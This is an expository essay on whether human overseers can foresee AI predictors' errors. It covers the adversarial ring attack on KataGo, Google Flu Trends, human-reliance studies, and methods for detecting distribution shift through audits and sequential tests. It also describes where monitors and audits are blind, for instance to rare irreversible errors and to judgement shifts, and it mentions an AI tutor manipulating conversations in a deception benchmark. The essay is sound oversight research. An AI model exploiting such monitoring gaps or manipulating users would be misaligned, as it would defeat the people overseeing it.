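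In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go-playing AI. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal weights. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary is otherwise a weak player and loses to human amateurs.

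In these games KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until late in the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. If we take the estimate to be 0.99, the average residual was 0.027 − 0.99, or about −0.96. An observer who recognised the ring and lowered the estimate to 0.03 would have cut the mean squared error from about 0.95 to 0.03.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before the attack. KataGo's estimates for the positions the attack targeted were very inaccurate, but they had been efficient relative to human players, meaning that apparently no player could have foreseen the errors.

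That changed once people had seen the adversary's games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. KataGo made the same errors as before, but it was no longer efficient relative to anyone who knew the attack.

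People who understood the attack also used it against other programs more successfully than the adversary did. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero even when the program examined 100,000 positions per move, and other people have since used the attack against several more programs. An overseer who understands why one predictor fails may therefore be able to foresee the errors of another she has never tested.

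The case poses a problem for the argument from ability, because KataGo is far better than Pelrine at judging Go positions in general, but he could still foresee some of its largest errors. The adversary's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo examined more positions per move, from 97.3% to 82% at a million positions and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

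In Go, unlike in most uses of a predictor, an opponent deliberately creates the difficult situations. Rings like these are so rare in ordinary games that a rule about them would hardly have tracked KataGo's errors on average. A predictor of human judgement may have no opponent, but an approval-directed agent's search for high ratings could have a similar effect.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Wang and colleagues fixed one weakness before they found the ring attack. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing power. They then added a rule that forbade such passes, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, the new adversary learned the ring attack.

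In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They added more positions as online players discovered new versions of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports how well this longer training worked. The table gives results from both papers.

| KataGo network | Version of the ring attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attack's win rate |
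|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| May 2024 | New adversary | 65,536 | 56% |

The first repair removed the errors that the original adversary could exploit. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary for about 50% longer, and it learned a slightly different way to use the ring. By May 2024 KataGo had received over twice as much defensive training as the 2023 network, but a new adversary still won more than half of its games. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a human expert can replicate these attacks.

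Repairs of this kind can make a predictor efficient again relative to people who know the old weakness, until someone finds a variant of it. Wang and colleagues note that retraining the adversary took more computing power per win than the original attack, so with enough defensive training, new attacks might take too much computing power to find. KataGo would then be efficient relative to anyone with limited computing power, even if it still had serious weaknesses.

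The transfer result helps explain why a few practice games were not enough. If 0.08% of training games involve a ring and an opponent then uses one in every game, the density ratio is 1/0.0008 = 1,250, so the bound on efficiency in deployment is uninformative unless the tolerance in training is below 0.0008. KataGo might have done well without such a guarantee, but it did not.

### Google Flu Trends

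An observer can also foresee errors without understanding their cause, as long as the true outcomes keep arriving. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures about two weeks later.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The errors persisted from week to week, and their size and direction varied with the season. Anyone who compared the latest official figures with Google's earlier estimates could therefore predict much of the current error.

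Google's flu estimates were no longer accurate or efficient. Their mean absolute error was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from the CDC's older reports. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches still contained useful information and the estimates were worth correcting.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's own changes to its search engine had altered what people searched for. If so, the same pattern of searches no longer indicated the same amount of flu, which resembles a judgement shift. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. Later methods, such as ARGO (2015), refit the relation between searches and flu every week using the latest official figures.

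Correcting Google's flu estimates took little effort because the CDC published its own flu figures every week, whether or not anyone doubted Google's. A predictor of human judgement has no such source, since people make the judgements it predicts only when someone asks them to.

### Whether people notice that an AI is less reliable

In both cases so far, observers had a specific clue, either a known trick or a record of recent errors. Experiments on people who work with AI suggest that without such a clue, people may not become more cautious when they should.

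Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, ran a randomised experiment on how people rely on a model under covariate shift. Participants relied on the model more for cases unlike its training data than for familiar ones. Telling them that the model might perform differently on different data reduced this excess reliance, but showing them the data distributions and the model's performance did not seem to help. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) also compared familiar and unfamiliar cases, in three prediction tasks. Interactive explanations of the AI's predictions made it seem more useful to participants but did little to improve their decisions.

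People who could tell which way the model was wrong would have had good reason to rely on it less, so greater reliance is some evidence that participants did not foresee the errors. It does not prove this, because someone may doubt a recommendation and follow it anyway if they have nothing better to go on.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations of someone's answer to one question after seeing that person's answer to another. People generalised in consistent ways, but language models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions that people chose to give them. People had considered those questions safe, so they did not foresee the errors, and accuracy was lower than they expected.

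More recently, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, deliberately varied the errors that 577 American adults saw an AI tool make when drawing diagrams. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Under the auction rules, participants did best by bidding exactly what they thought that chance was worth.

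Participants bid $0.27 on average after seeing one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. For comparison, a 90% chance of winning $0.50 is worth $0.45, and a 50% chance is worth $0.25. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20 cents. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked risk. Still, it suggests that an overseer who has seen errors become more common may adjust too little.

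Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than failures on hard ones, since people find easy failures surprising. Average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice. Their main tests compare average bids, so we can't tell from them whether participants bid less for the kinds of diagram on which the tool had failed. Lower bids for those kinds would have been better evidence of foresight than a general loss of confidence.

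### How much foresight there is in a rejected suggestion

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* to estimate roughly how well people can foresee a model's errors. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 420 people on questions about general knowledge, long texts, specialist subjects and deception. On the main test set of 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of human participants 49.9%.

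Xu and colleagues then selected the questions on which the model was least confident and kept 122 of them for testing. The model answered 37.7% of these correctly. A new group of participants saw the model's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own.

The suggestions helped mostly when the model was right. Human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model answered correctly. On the others, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not statistically significant. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

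Their reactions therefore contained some information about the model's errors. The model was right on 46 of the 122 questions (38%). If we apply the two adoption rates to these totals, it was right in about 43% of the cases where participants adopted a suggestion and 26% of the cases where they rejected both. An overseer who already knew the 38% average could use this difference to adjust her estimate of whether the model was right, but this would lower the mean squared error by only about 3%.

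This is close to a fall in accuracy without a loss of efficiency, at least relative to these participants. The figure is approximate, partly because participants could adopt the model's second suggestion when its first was wrong. They were not experts, and specialists might have been much better at telling which suggestions to reject.

Someone who knew for each question whether to trust the model or the unassisted human majority would have been right 53.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. But Xu and colleagues could not tell very well which to trust. Their best method of choosing between human and model answers by confidence beat the model by only 0.4 percentage points on the full test set, and the study was too small to establish a gain of that size.

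The questions about deception show what a more specific rule might achieve. In Hidden Agenda, a set of 100 conversations, participants judged whether an AI tutor's behaviour was suspicious. The model missed social manipulation that people noticed, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, but it detected technical threats that they missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. Xu and colleagues describe the two sets of errors as almost entirely separate.

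An overseer with the rule "the model misses social manipulation" could therefore have foreseen some of its errors, so the model was probably not efficient relative to her. But Xu and colleagues found the pattern by reading the errors afterwards, so the rule still needs to be tested on new conversations. The model's confidence would not have helped her foresee errors, because across the three sets of deception questions, its correct answers were no more likely than its wrong ones to come with high confidence.

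### Errors on unfamiliar images

People may try to anticipate an AI's errors by asking whether they would find a case difficult, but this works only if the same cases are difficult for the AI. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors that people and image-recognition networks made as pictures became harder to recognise.

The researchers used existing data in which people and networks named the objects in distorted pictures. The data covered 65 combinations of distortion and severity, including different degrees of blur and reduced contrast, with four people tested on each. The researchers ranked the combinations by how much they lowered human accuracy, rather than by how far the pictures differed from a network's training data. They then checked whether people and networks failed on the same pictures and, when both failed, whether they gave the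 same wrong answers.

When pictures were moderately distorted, people's errors were more like other people's than like the networks'. For some distortions, people agreed more about which pictures were hard even as their accuracy fell. Under the most severe distortion, people did no better than chance and no longer failed on the same pictures.

If this pattern holds for other tasks, an overseer who judges whether a case looks hard will mostly find the cases that other people would get wrong, and will miss many of the network's errors. She can do better by answering the question herself, because when her errors differ from the network's, her answer contains information that the network lacks. So under moderate distortion, networks can lose accuracy without becoming efficient relative to a person who looks at the picture.

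If a picture is so distorted that a person can only guess what it shows, she has no useful answer to compare with the network's. Whether or not the network is still accurate, she cannot foresee its errors unless she knows of some tendency in its answers, such as calling every unclear picture a clock. As cases become less familiar, an overseer might therefore become more useful at first and then stop being useful.

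These conclusions about foresight are inferred from the overlap between errors. The participants named objects and did not try to predict a network's answers. The comparison also depends on the type of network. Models trained on both pictures and text made the most human-like errors overall, but the paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about which of the other two types tested is closer to people under moderate distortion.

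### Corrections on new topics

Byun and Wilder tested whether the correction an overseer learns to make to a predictor in familiar situations also works in new ones. They used the forecasts from which they had calculated the correlation between human and model errors.

The researchers combined the human and model forecasts by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the two. They fitted the constant and weights on every topic except one, then applied the formula to the omitted topic. For comparison, they fitted a second formula to half of the questions from that topic and tested it on the other half. If human and model forecasts relate to the truth in the same way across topics, the first formula should do about as well as the second.

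On ForecastBench, the borrowed formula did better than the local formula on questions about prices (mean squared error of 0.178 versus 0.343), perhaps because it drew on more data. It also did slightly better on questions about data series, but slightly worse on questions about violent events (0.121 versus 0.111) and questions from prediction markets (0.170 versus 0.137). The difference on prices was the largest of the four, but it is also one of the least certain, because the local formula's results there varied a lot between random splits of the data.

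The borrowed formula did worse on seven of the ten topics in the social science survey experiments. The table shows the three topics where error increased most.

| Topic left out | Error with borrowed formula | Error with local formula |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 0.0205 | 0.0133 |
| Attitudes to immigration | 0.0029 | 0.0005 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |

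For the last two topics, the borrowed formula's error was more than six times the local formula's. We can treat the combined forecast as the predictor. A better correction existed, but an overseer with records only from other topics could not have known it. If the overseer's test class includes such formulas, the combined forecast was inefficient by the exact definition. But in Yudkowsky's informal sense, it was efficient in this respect until the overseer saw some outcomes on the new topic.

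Old records were still useful in the survey experiments, where the borrowed formula's error was at most 0.0205 on any topic, while the error of the model's own forecasts averaged 0.0285. If the ten topics cover all of those experiments, the borrowed formula must have been more accurate than the model on average, so an overseer with human forecasts could improve on the model before seeing any outcomes on the new topic.

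The same comparison looks even more favourable on ForecastBench, but the errors reported there are somewhat suspect. Both the model and the expert forecasters did much worse than 0.25, the error anyone can get on yes-or-no questions by always answering one half. That would be remarkably poor for experienced forecasters.

Byun and Wilder also checked whether an overseer could tell in advance when the formula would fail. They measured how human and model forecasts varied together, which can be done without knowing the outcomes. On ForecastBench, this relation sometimes changed on the same topics as the formula's performance, but it changed most for prices, where the borrowed formula did better. In the survey experiments, changes in the relation had no consistent connection to changes in performance. They conclude that the relation can vary with the task in ways that are hard to anticipate.

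### What nobody has measured

None of these studies tested whether the same overseer could predict the direction of errors in a predictor of human judgement both before and after a shift. Pelrine's foresight improved because he learned something new, while KataGo stayed the same. The participants who saw GPT-5-mini's suggestions were judging questions with known answers, and Xu and colleagues did not test the same people on the questions where the model was confident. Byun and Wilder used a formula to carry a correction from one topic to another, so their results don't show whether a person would have known when to abandon the correction.

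*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes an older experiment in which forecasters predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about claims from a history book. The organisers then compared the predictions with her actual conclusions. The experiment is close to Christiano's scheme in one respect, since the target was one person's considered judgement and the organisers could check the predictions by asking her.

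But the forecasters were people, and the experiment did not test whether an overseer could foresee the direction of their errors. It also had no planned shift from familiar claims to unfamiliar ones. A version with an AI predictor could add that shift by having Van Nostrand also assess claims from a second book on a very different subject. It could add the test by asking someone who knows her well to bet on the predictor's errors for each book.

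## Detecting the change from deployment data

The overseer of a deployed predictor may want to know whether the inputs have changed, accuracy has fallen, or the errors have become foreseeable. Any one of these can happen alone. When the foundation opened its programme to similar applicants from a neighbouring country, the inputs changed a little and nothing else did. The budget ceiling made some errors foreseeable while the proposals and the predictor's accuracy stayed the same. If the reviewer's scores became more erratic, but no higher or lower on average, accuracy would fall even though the proposals stayed the same and the programme officer still couldn't foresee the direction of any error.

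Each question also needs different data. To compare inputs, the foundation needs only the proposals, which it already has. To measure accuracy, it needs the reviewer's verdicts as well. To find out whether errors have become foreseeable, it also needs to know which rules the officer could apply.

### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test calculates how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Images and documents have too many features for a direct comparison to work well, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduced each image to a few numbers. They altered two standard sets of images in ten ways and tried several kinds of reduction. They got the best results by running an existing image classifier on the old and new images and comparing the probabilities it gave to each category.

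This test detected the change in 47% of trials with 100 new images and in 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large changes but only 14% of small ones.

A detected change may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests for change correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. The tests even found a difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in one part leaned slightly to the right. Researchers usually treat that division as random.

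Comparing the predictor's outputs detects a change only if the new cases alter them. The foundation's predictor gave most laboratory buildings 0.95, as it did many ordinary proposals. If the overall share of 0.95s stayed the same, this test would miss the new cases. Comparing the proposals' text would probably identify the buildings quickly.

Rabanser and colleagues also trained a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then looked at the inputs it most confidently classified as new. For MNIST, many of these were sixes. For the foundation, the list might consist largely of laboratory buildings. An officer who saw it might remember the reviewer's complaints about those buildings, which are evidence about the predictor's errors that the comparison itself doesn't provide.

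### Estimating accuracy without new verdicts

A predictor's average confidence in its preferred answers gives a simple estimate of its accuracy. If the average is 0.9, we might expect 90% of those answers to be right. This assumes that its probabilities are still correct after the shift. The foundation's overconfident predictor kept giving probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 when it was right only 70% of the time, so this method would have put its accuracy at 95%.

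*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) makes a weaker assumption. Its method sets a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of cases below it equals the known error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimate of the new error rate. The probabilities don't have to be correct, but the share of cases below the threshold must still match the error rate on new data. The method would not have helped the foundation, because the predictor's confidence did not change.

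A third approach trains two predictors on the same data with different random settings and takes their rate of disagreement as the error rate. Suppose that each predicts approval or rejection, each is wrong in a share e of cases, and both are wrong in a share b. They disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

2(e − b).

This equals e only if b is half of e, meaning that when one predictor is wrong, the other is also wrong half of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the estimated error rate is zero. Disagreement would therefore reveal a problem if one predictor gave a laboratory 0.95 and the other gave it 0.05, but not if both overrated eminent applicants.

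Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many datasets. The table shows how many percentage points each method's estimate was from the true accuracy, on average, after a standard correction to the predictor's confidence.

| Deployment data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected anew | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
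| Living things, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new varieties | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new varieties | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold was the most accurate method in every row, but all three methods did far worse on kinds of object missing from training, which are the cases where an overseer would most want an estimate.

Later methods improve on parts of this. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each category, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and rare categories make this worse. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the size of the predictor's errors, then raise an alarm when the second model flags too many cases. This can work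 even if the second model is quite poor. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in error size, yet after a shift, usually no more than a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

Amoukou and colleagues cite earlier work that found the size of an error is often easier to predict than its direction. Their method could therefore warn an overseer that a predictor had become less accurate even if it remained efficient relative to her. But their guarantee against false alarms holds only if the second model wrongly flags no larger a share of all cases after the shift than before it. They do not claim that this condition always holds, and nobody can check it without new verdicts.

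### Why no such method works for every shift

Suppose half of the foundation's proposals look strong and half look weak. The reviewer approves 90% of the strong-looking ones and 30% of the weak-looking ones, and the predictor gives exactly these probabilities. If the officer treats any probability above one half as a prediction of approval, she is wrong about 10% of the strong-looking proposals and 30% of the weak-looking ones, or 20% overall.

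Then the share of strong-looking proposals falls to a quarter. If this is a covariate shift, the reviewer still approves 90% and 30%, and the error rate rises to

0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.25.

But perhaps the foundation is receiving more bad proposals, while good and bad ones look the same as they did before. In training, 75% of approved proposals looked strong, and so did 12.5% of rejected ones. For a quarter of all proposals to look strong now, the reviewer must be approving only 20% of them. The officer is wrong about approved proposals that look weak and rejected ones that look strong, so her error rate falls to

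0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.15.

The foundation receives the same mix of descriptions either way. An officer with perfect knowledge of the training data and unlimited new proposals could not tell whether the error rate had risen to 25% or fallen to 15%, or whether the estimates had become biased. The estimates are still right on average in the first case, but in the second they are too high for both kinds of proposal, because the reviewer now approves only 60% of the strong-looking ones and about 7% of the weak-looking ones.

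Garg and colleagues use a similar example and prove the general result. Without restrictions on the predictor, old verdicts and new inputs determine its accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also determines how verdicts depend on inputs in deployment. An overseer who knew how they depend on inputs could work out the best possible predictions herself. Every method that needs no new verdicts therefore relies on such an assumption, and fails when it is false. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these methods usually assume no judgement shift.

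A shift in judgement that leaves the inputs unchanged is the clearest case of a change that the inputs alone can't reveal. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such a shift, and none of its substitute measures of performance changed at all, because they were calculated from the inputs. When the scandal lowered the overseer's ratings of familiar purchases, someone would have had to ask the overseer for a rating to detect the drop.

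### Random audits

In an audit, the human gives the real judgement on a randomly chosen case. Christiano's scheme includes audits automatically because it sometimes consults the human. Audits require no assumption about the kind of shift, but they can be slow.

Suppose the officer wants to notice if the error rate has risen from 5% to 10%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard formula for the number of audits is

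n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05]² ≈ 150.

She would expect seven or eight errors in 150 audits at the old rate and fifteen at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about twelve or thirteen. If she audits 1% of decisions, collecting 150 audits takes 15,000 decisions. At the new rate, about 1,500 of those are wrong, 750 more than at the old rate.

The number of audits needed to detect a change depends heavily on its size. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100 audits. Detecting a rise to 30%, as with the archaeology projects, takes 14, with an alarm at the third error.

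How long this takes depends on the rate of decisions. A foundation that receives 3,000 proposals a year and audits 1% of them would need five years to collect 150 audits. Christiano's fleet of machines, at ten consultations a day, would collect them in fifteen days, but by then the machines would have made 15 million decisions, 1.5 million of them wrong. Auditing 1% of the fleet's decisions would yield 150 audits in about 22 minutes, but would require 10,000 considered judgements a day.

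Random audits are useful against frequent, moderate errors but offer little protection against a single irreversible one. If the officer audits a random 1% of decisions, she will miss an average of 99 disastrous errors before catching one, however rare the disasters are, because each has the same 1% chance of being audited. At Christiano's audit rate of one in 100,000, she will miss an average of 99,999. Catching the error may not prevent that disaster either, because in his scheme the human can answer long after the machine has acted.

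### Aiming audits at unfamiliar cases

The officer can save effort by auditing the cases most likely to have changed. Suppose 5% of the proposals are of an unfamiliar kind, on which the error rate is 30%, and the rate on the rest is still 5%. The overall rate is then

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0625.

The officer needs about 2,000 uniformly random audits to tell 6.25% from 5%. If she separates the unfamiliar cases from the others, she needs only 14 unfamiliar cases. It takes about 280 random audits to find that many, or 14 audits if she audits only unfamiliar cases.

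Aiming audits works only if the overseer knows where errors are likely. The proposals above the budget ceiling looked familiar, so audits aimed at unfamiliar proposals would have missed them. It seems sensible to aim some audits and spread the rest over all decisions, so that each has some chance of being audited.

The officer must then weight the results. If half of her audits go to unfamiliar cases, she will find errors in about 17.5% of all the cases she audits, almost three times the true overall rate. To correct this, she multiplies the error rate for each kind of case by that kind's share of all decisions, then adds the results. But if she chooses cases because something about them worries her, and nobody records what it was, she cannot calculate the weights.

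*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which past decisions determined whose outcomes are known and the new population differs from the old one. Its method corrects for both, and in tests on hospital records it estimated the true error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one. The method assumes that whose outcomes are known depends only on recorded features, and the officer's unrecorded worries would violate that assumption.

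Software can help choose which inputs to label. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the inputs that their second classifier most confidently classifies as new, and report needing labels for only 0.1% to 1% of inputs. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates accuracy without labels as conditions gradually change, and requests labels where the estimate becomes uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this made better use of a limited number of labels than other ways of choosing what to label. Both approaches can still miss a change in how the human judges familiar cases.

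### Tests that allow constant checking

The calculation of 150 audits assumes that the officer waits for all of them and checks the results once. In practice she would probably check after every audit, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checking with an ordinary test set to a 10% false-alarm rate. The actual rate stayed near 10% when they checked once, but quickly exceeded 10% when they checked continuously.

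An imaginary bet avoids the problem. The officer starts with a pot of 1 and bets at each audit that the predictor is wrong. If it is, the pot doubles. If it is right, the pot shrinks to 18/19 of its value. When the true error rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1,

so she can't expect to gain. A theorem known as Ville's inequality says that in a fair game like this, the chance that the pot *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore look after every audit, raise the alarm if the pot reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over any length of time.

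If the error rate is 10% from the start, the pot takes roughly 160 audits on average to reach 20. At 30%, it takes about 20 audits. Constant checking thus has little downside for the officer, and she finds out about large changes early.

But a long period of good performance delays detection. After 1,000 audits at an error rate of 5%, the pot has typically shrunk to less than a millionth of its starting value. If the rate then rises to 10%, the officer needs nearly 1,000 more audits for the pot to reach 20. She can shorten this delay by starting a new bet at every audit and raising the alarm when any of them reaches a higher target. With a target of 1,000, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 audits apart, and she detects a rise to 10% within about 350 audits on average.

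Podkopaev and Ramdas use a more general version that allows for uncertainty about the original error rate and lets the overseer ignore small increases. It raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the average error in deployment exceeds the original error by more than a chosen margin. It works for any kind of shift, even if the true answers arrive late. In one experiment they altered handwritten digits in several ways, and the only change that consistently did serious harm to the predictor's accuracy was moving the digit within the image. They note that, to a person, this arguably looks like the least harmful change. An overseer judging by eye might therefore have worried about the wrong images.

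Predicted answers can reduce the number of real ones needed. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to predict answers for unaudited cases, then use the audited cases to correct for its mistakes. The limit on false alarms holds even if the second model is bad. They tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one real answer and fifteen predicted ones at each step. They began adding harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only the real answers. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, it came at about step 450.

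The saving was modest, and the alarm was still late, even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Part of the delay came from tracking the average error since monitoring began, which included the 200 good steps. In a separate test on images, a method that used no real answers never raised an alarm during the experiment.

An alarm is more useful if it indicates what kind of shift has happened. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs one test on the inputs and another on the errors. If the inputs change mildly, the method reweights the old data and continues monitoring. If the errors become surprising while the inputs look unchanged, it diagnoses a judgement shift. The paper's example is a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An influx of young adults, whom the training data covers well, should not cause an alarm. A much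 older population should, and so should a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children. Only the microbe changes the risk for patients with the same description.

All of these tests can miss a loss of efficiency like the one the budget ceiling caused, because they track the size of the errors. The officer could instead apply the same kind of test to the product c(x)·r, where c is a rule such as "proposals above the ceiling are overrated" and r is the residual. The average product would soon be clearly positive. But she would have to think of the rule first, which depends on her own foresight.

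### When the target is a considered judgement

The experiments above used questions with known answers, such as which digit an image shows. A predictor of human judgement may instead estimate what someone would conclude after long reflection, so each audit requires that person to do the reflecting. If the reviewer needs four hours per proposal, 150 audits take 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. If the target is what she would think after a month, one reviewer working on one case at a time would need more than twelve years, and the deployment data would probably shift several more times before she finished.

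Quick judgements could partly replace the second model in Zhang and colleagues' method. The reviewer would give a ten-minute verdict on many proposals and a considered verdict on a random few, and the considered verdicts would be used to correct the quick ones. Suppose the predictor's errors as measured by the two kinds of verdict have a correlation of 0.7. If quick verdicts took almost no time by comparison, the foundation would need about half as many considered ones for the same precision. But the two kinds of verdict are most likely to differ on new kinds of proposal, where first impressions may be a poor guide, so the reduction may be smallest after a shift.

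The reviewer may also be unsure. Suppose there is a conclusion she would eventually settle on, but in an audit she gives the opposite verdict 10% of the time, at random. If the predictor is wrong about her settled conclusion in 5% of cases, the audits will show an apparent error rate of

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14.

If the true rate rises to 10%, the apparent rate rises only to 18%. Detecting this increase takes about 500 audits instead of 150. If the reviewer was consistent about familiar proposals but is unsure about new ones, the apparent error rate rises from 5% to 14% even though the predictor is as good as before.

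The foundation could estimate her inconsistency by showing her some proposals twice. If her mistakes on the two occasions were independent, she would contradict herself on 18% of these proposals. But she may remember her first answers, which would make her look more consistent than she is. Waiting several months before the second showing would help, but she might have changed her mind in the meantime for good reasons.

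There may also be no settled conclusion. The reviewer might approve a project that combines archaeology with genetics if she talked to a geneticist first, and reject it if she started with an archaeologist. An audit would then record only one of the verdicts she could have reached. The foundation could define the target as her verdict after a fixed procedure, in which she consults the same advisers in the same order. This would at least make the predictor's errors measurable. If her verdict still varies by chance under that procedure, the predictor should give probabilities, and the foundation should check that they are calibrated.

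## Testing the overseer against the predictor again

A test during training can show that one overseer, with certain tools, could not foresee the errors of one version of a predictor on one set of cases. The overseer, the tools, the predictor and the cases can all change after deployment. The research foundation may start receiving proposals for laboratory buildings, or its programme officer may hear about a new budget ceiling. Errors that an overseer could once foresee can also become unforeseeable, for instance when an experienced officer retires and her successor has never met the reviewer.

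An overseer can become able to foresee a predictor's errors even if the predictor hasn't changed, as happened when players learned the attack on KataGo. Accuracy audits and continuous monitoring would not have detected this, because they don't test what the overseer can foresee. Efficiency is a relation between the overseer and the predictor, so a re-test has to involve both.

### A protocol for the re-test

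Suppose the predictor estimates the score, from 0 to 1, that the reviewer will give each proposal. The foundation wants to know whether the officer can foresee the predictor's errors on laboratory buildings.

1. The foundation freezes the predictor for the whole test. This includes any recent verdicts in its input, because adding new ones could change its estimates.
2. The foundation picks building proposals at random from those that arrive in deployment.
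3. The officer gets what she would have in ordinary work, which is a summary, the predictor's estimate, five minutes and her usual tools.
4. She writes down a correction, meaning the amount she would add to the estimate. If she has no opinion, she writes zero. She can't change it later.
5. The reviewer gives a considered score without seeing the estimate or the correction.
6. The foundation compares the squared error of each estimate with and without the correction.

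The officer has to commit to her corrections before she learns the reviewer's opinion because, once she knows that the reviewer disliked a proposal, she can easily find a reason why the estimate had looked too high all along. She doesn't have to explain her corrections, so the test also covers hunches that nobody could write as rules in a test class.

If the officer's correction is k, it lowers the squared error by 2kr − k², where r is the residual. The foundation should look at the average of this quantity and also at the average of k·r alone, because the two can have opposite signs. Suppose the estimates are 0.1 too high on average and the officer subtracts 0.3 from every one. The average of k·r is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is positive because she corrected in the right direction. But the average reduction in squared error is 2 × 0.03 − 0.09 = −0.03, so her corrections made the estimates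 worse. By the gain formula, the best correction is 0.03/0.09, or one third, of the size she chose. The predictor was not efficient relative to her, but a foundation that only compared the errors with and without her corrections would have concluded that she had nothing to add.

### How many cases the test needs

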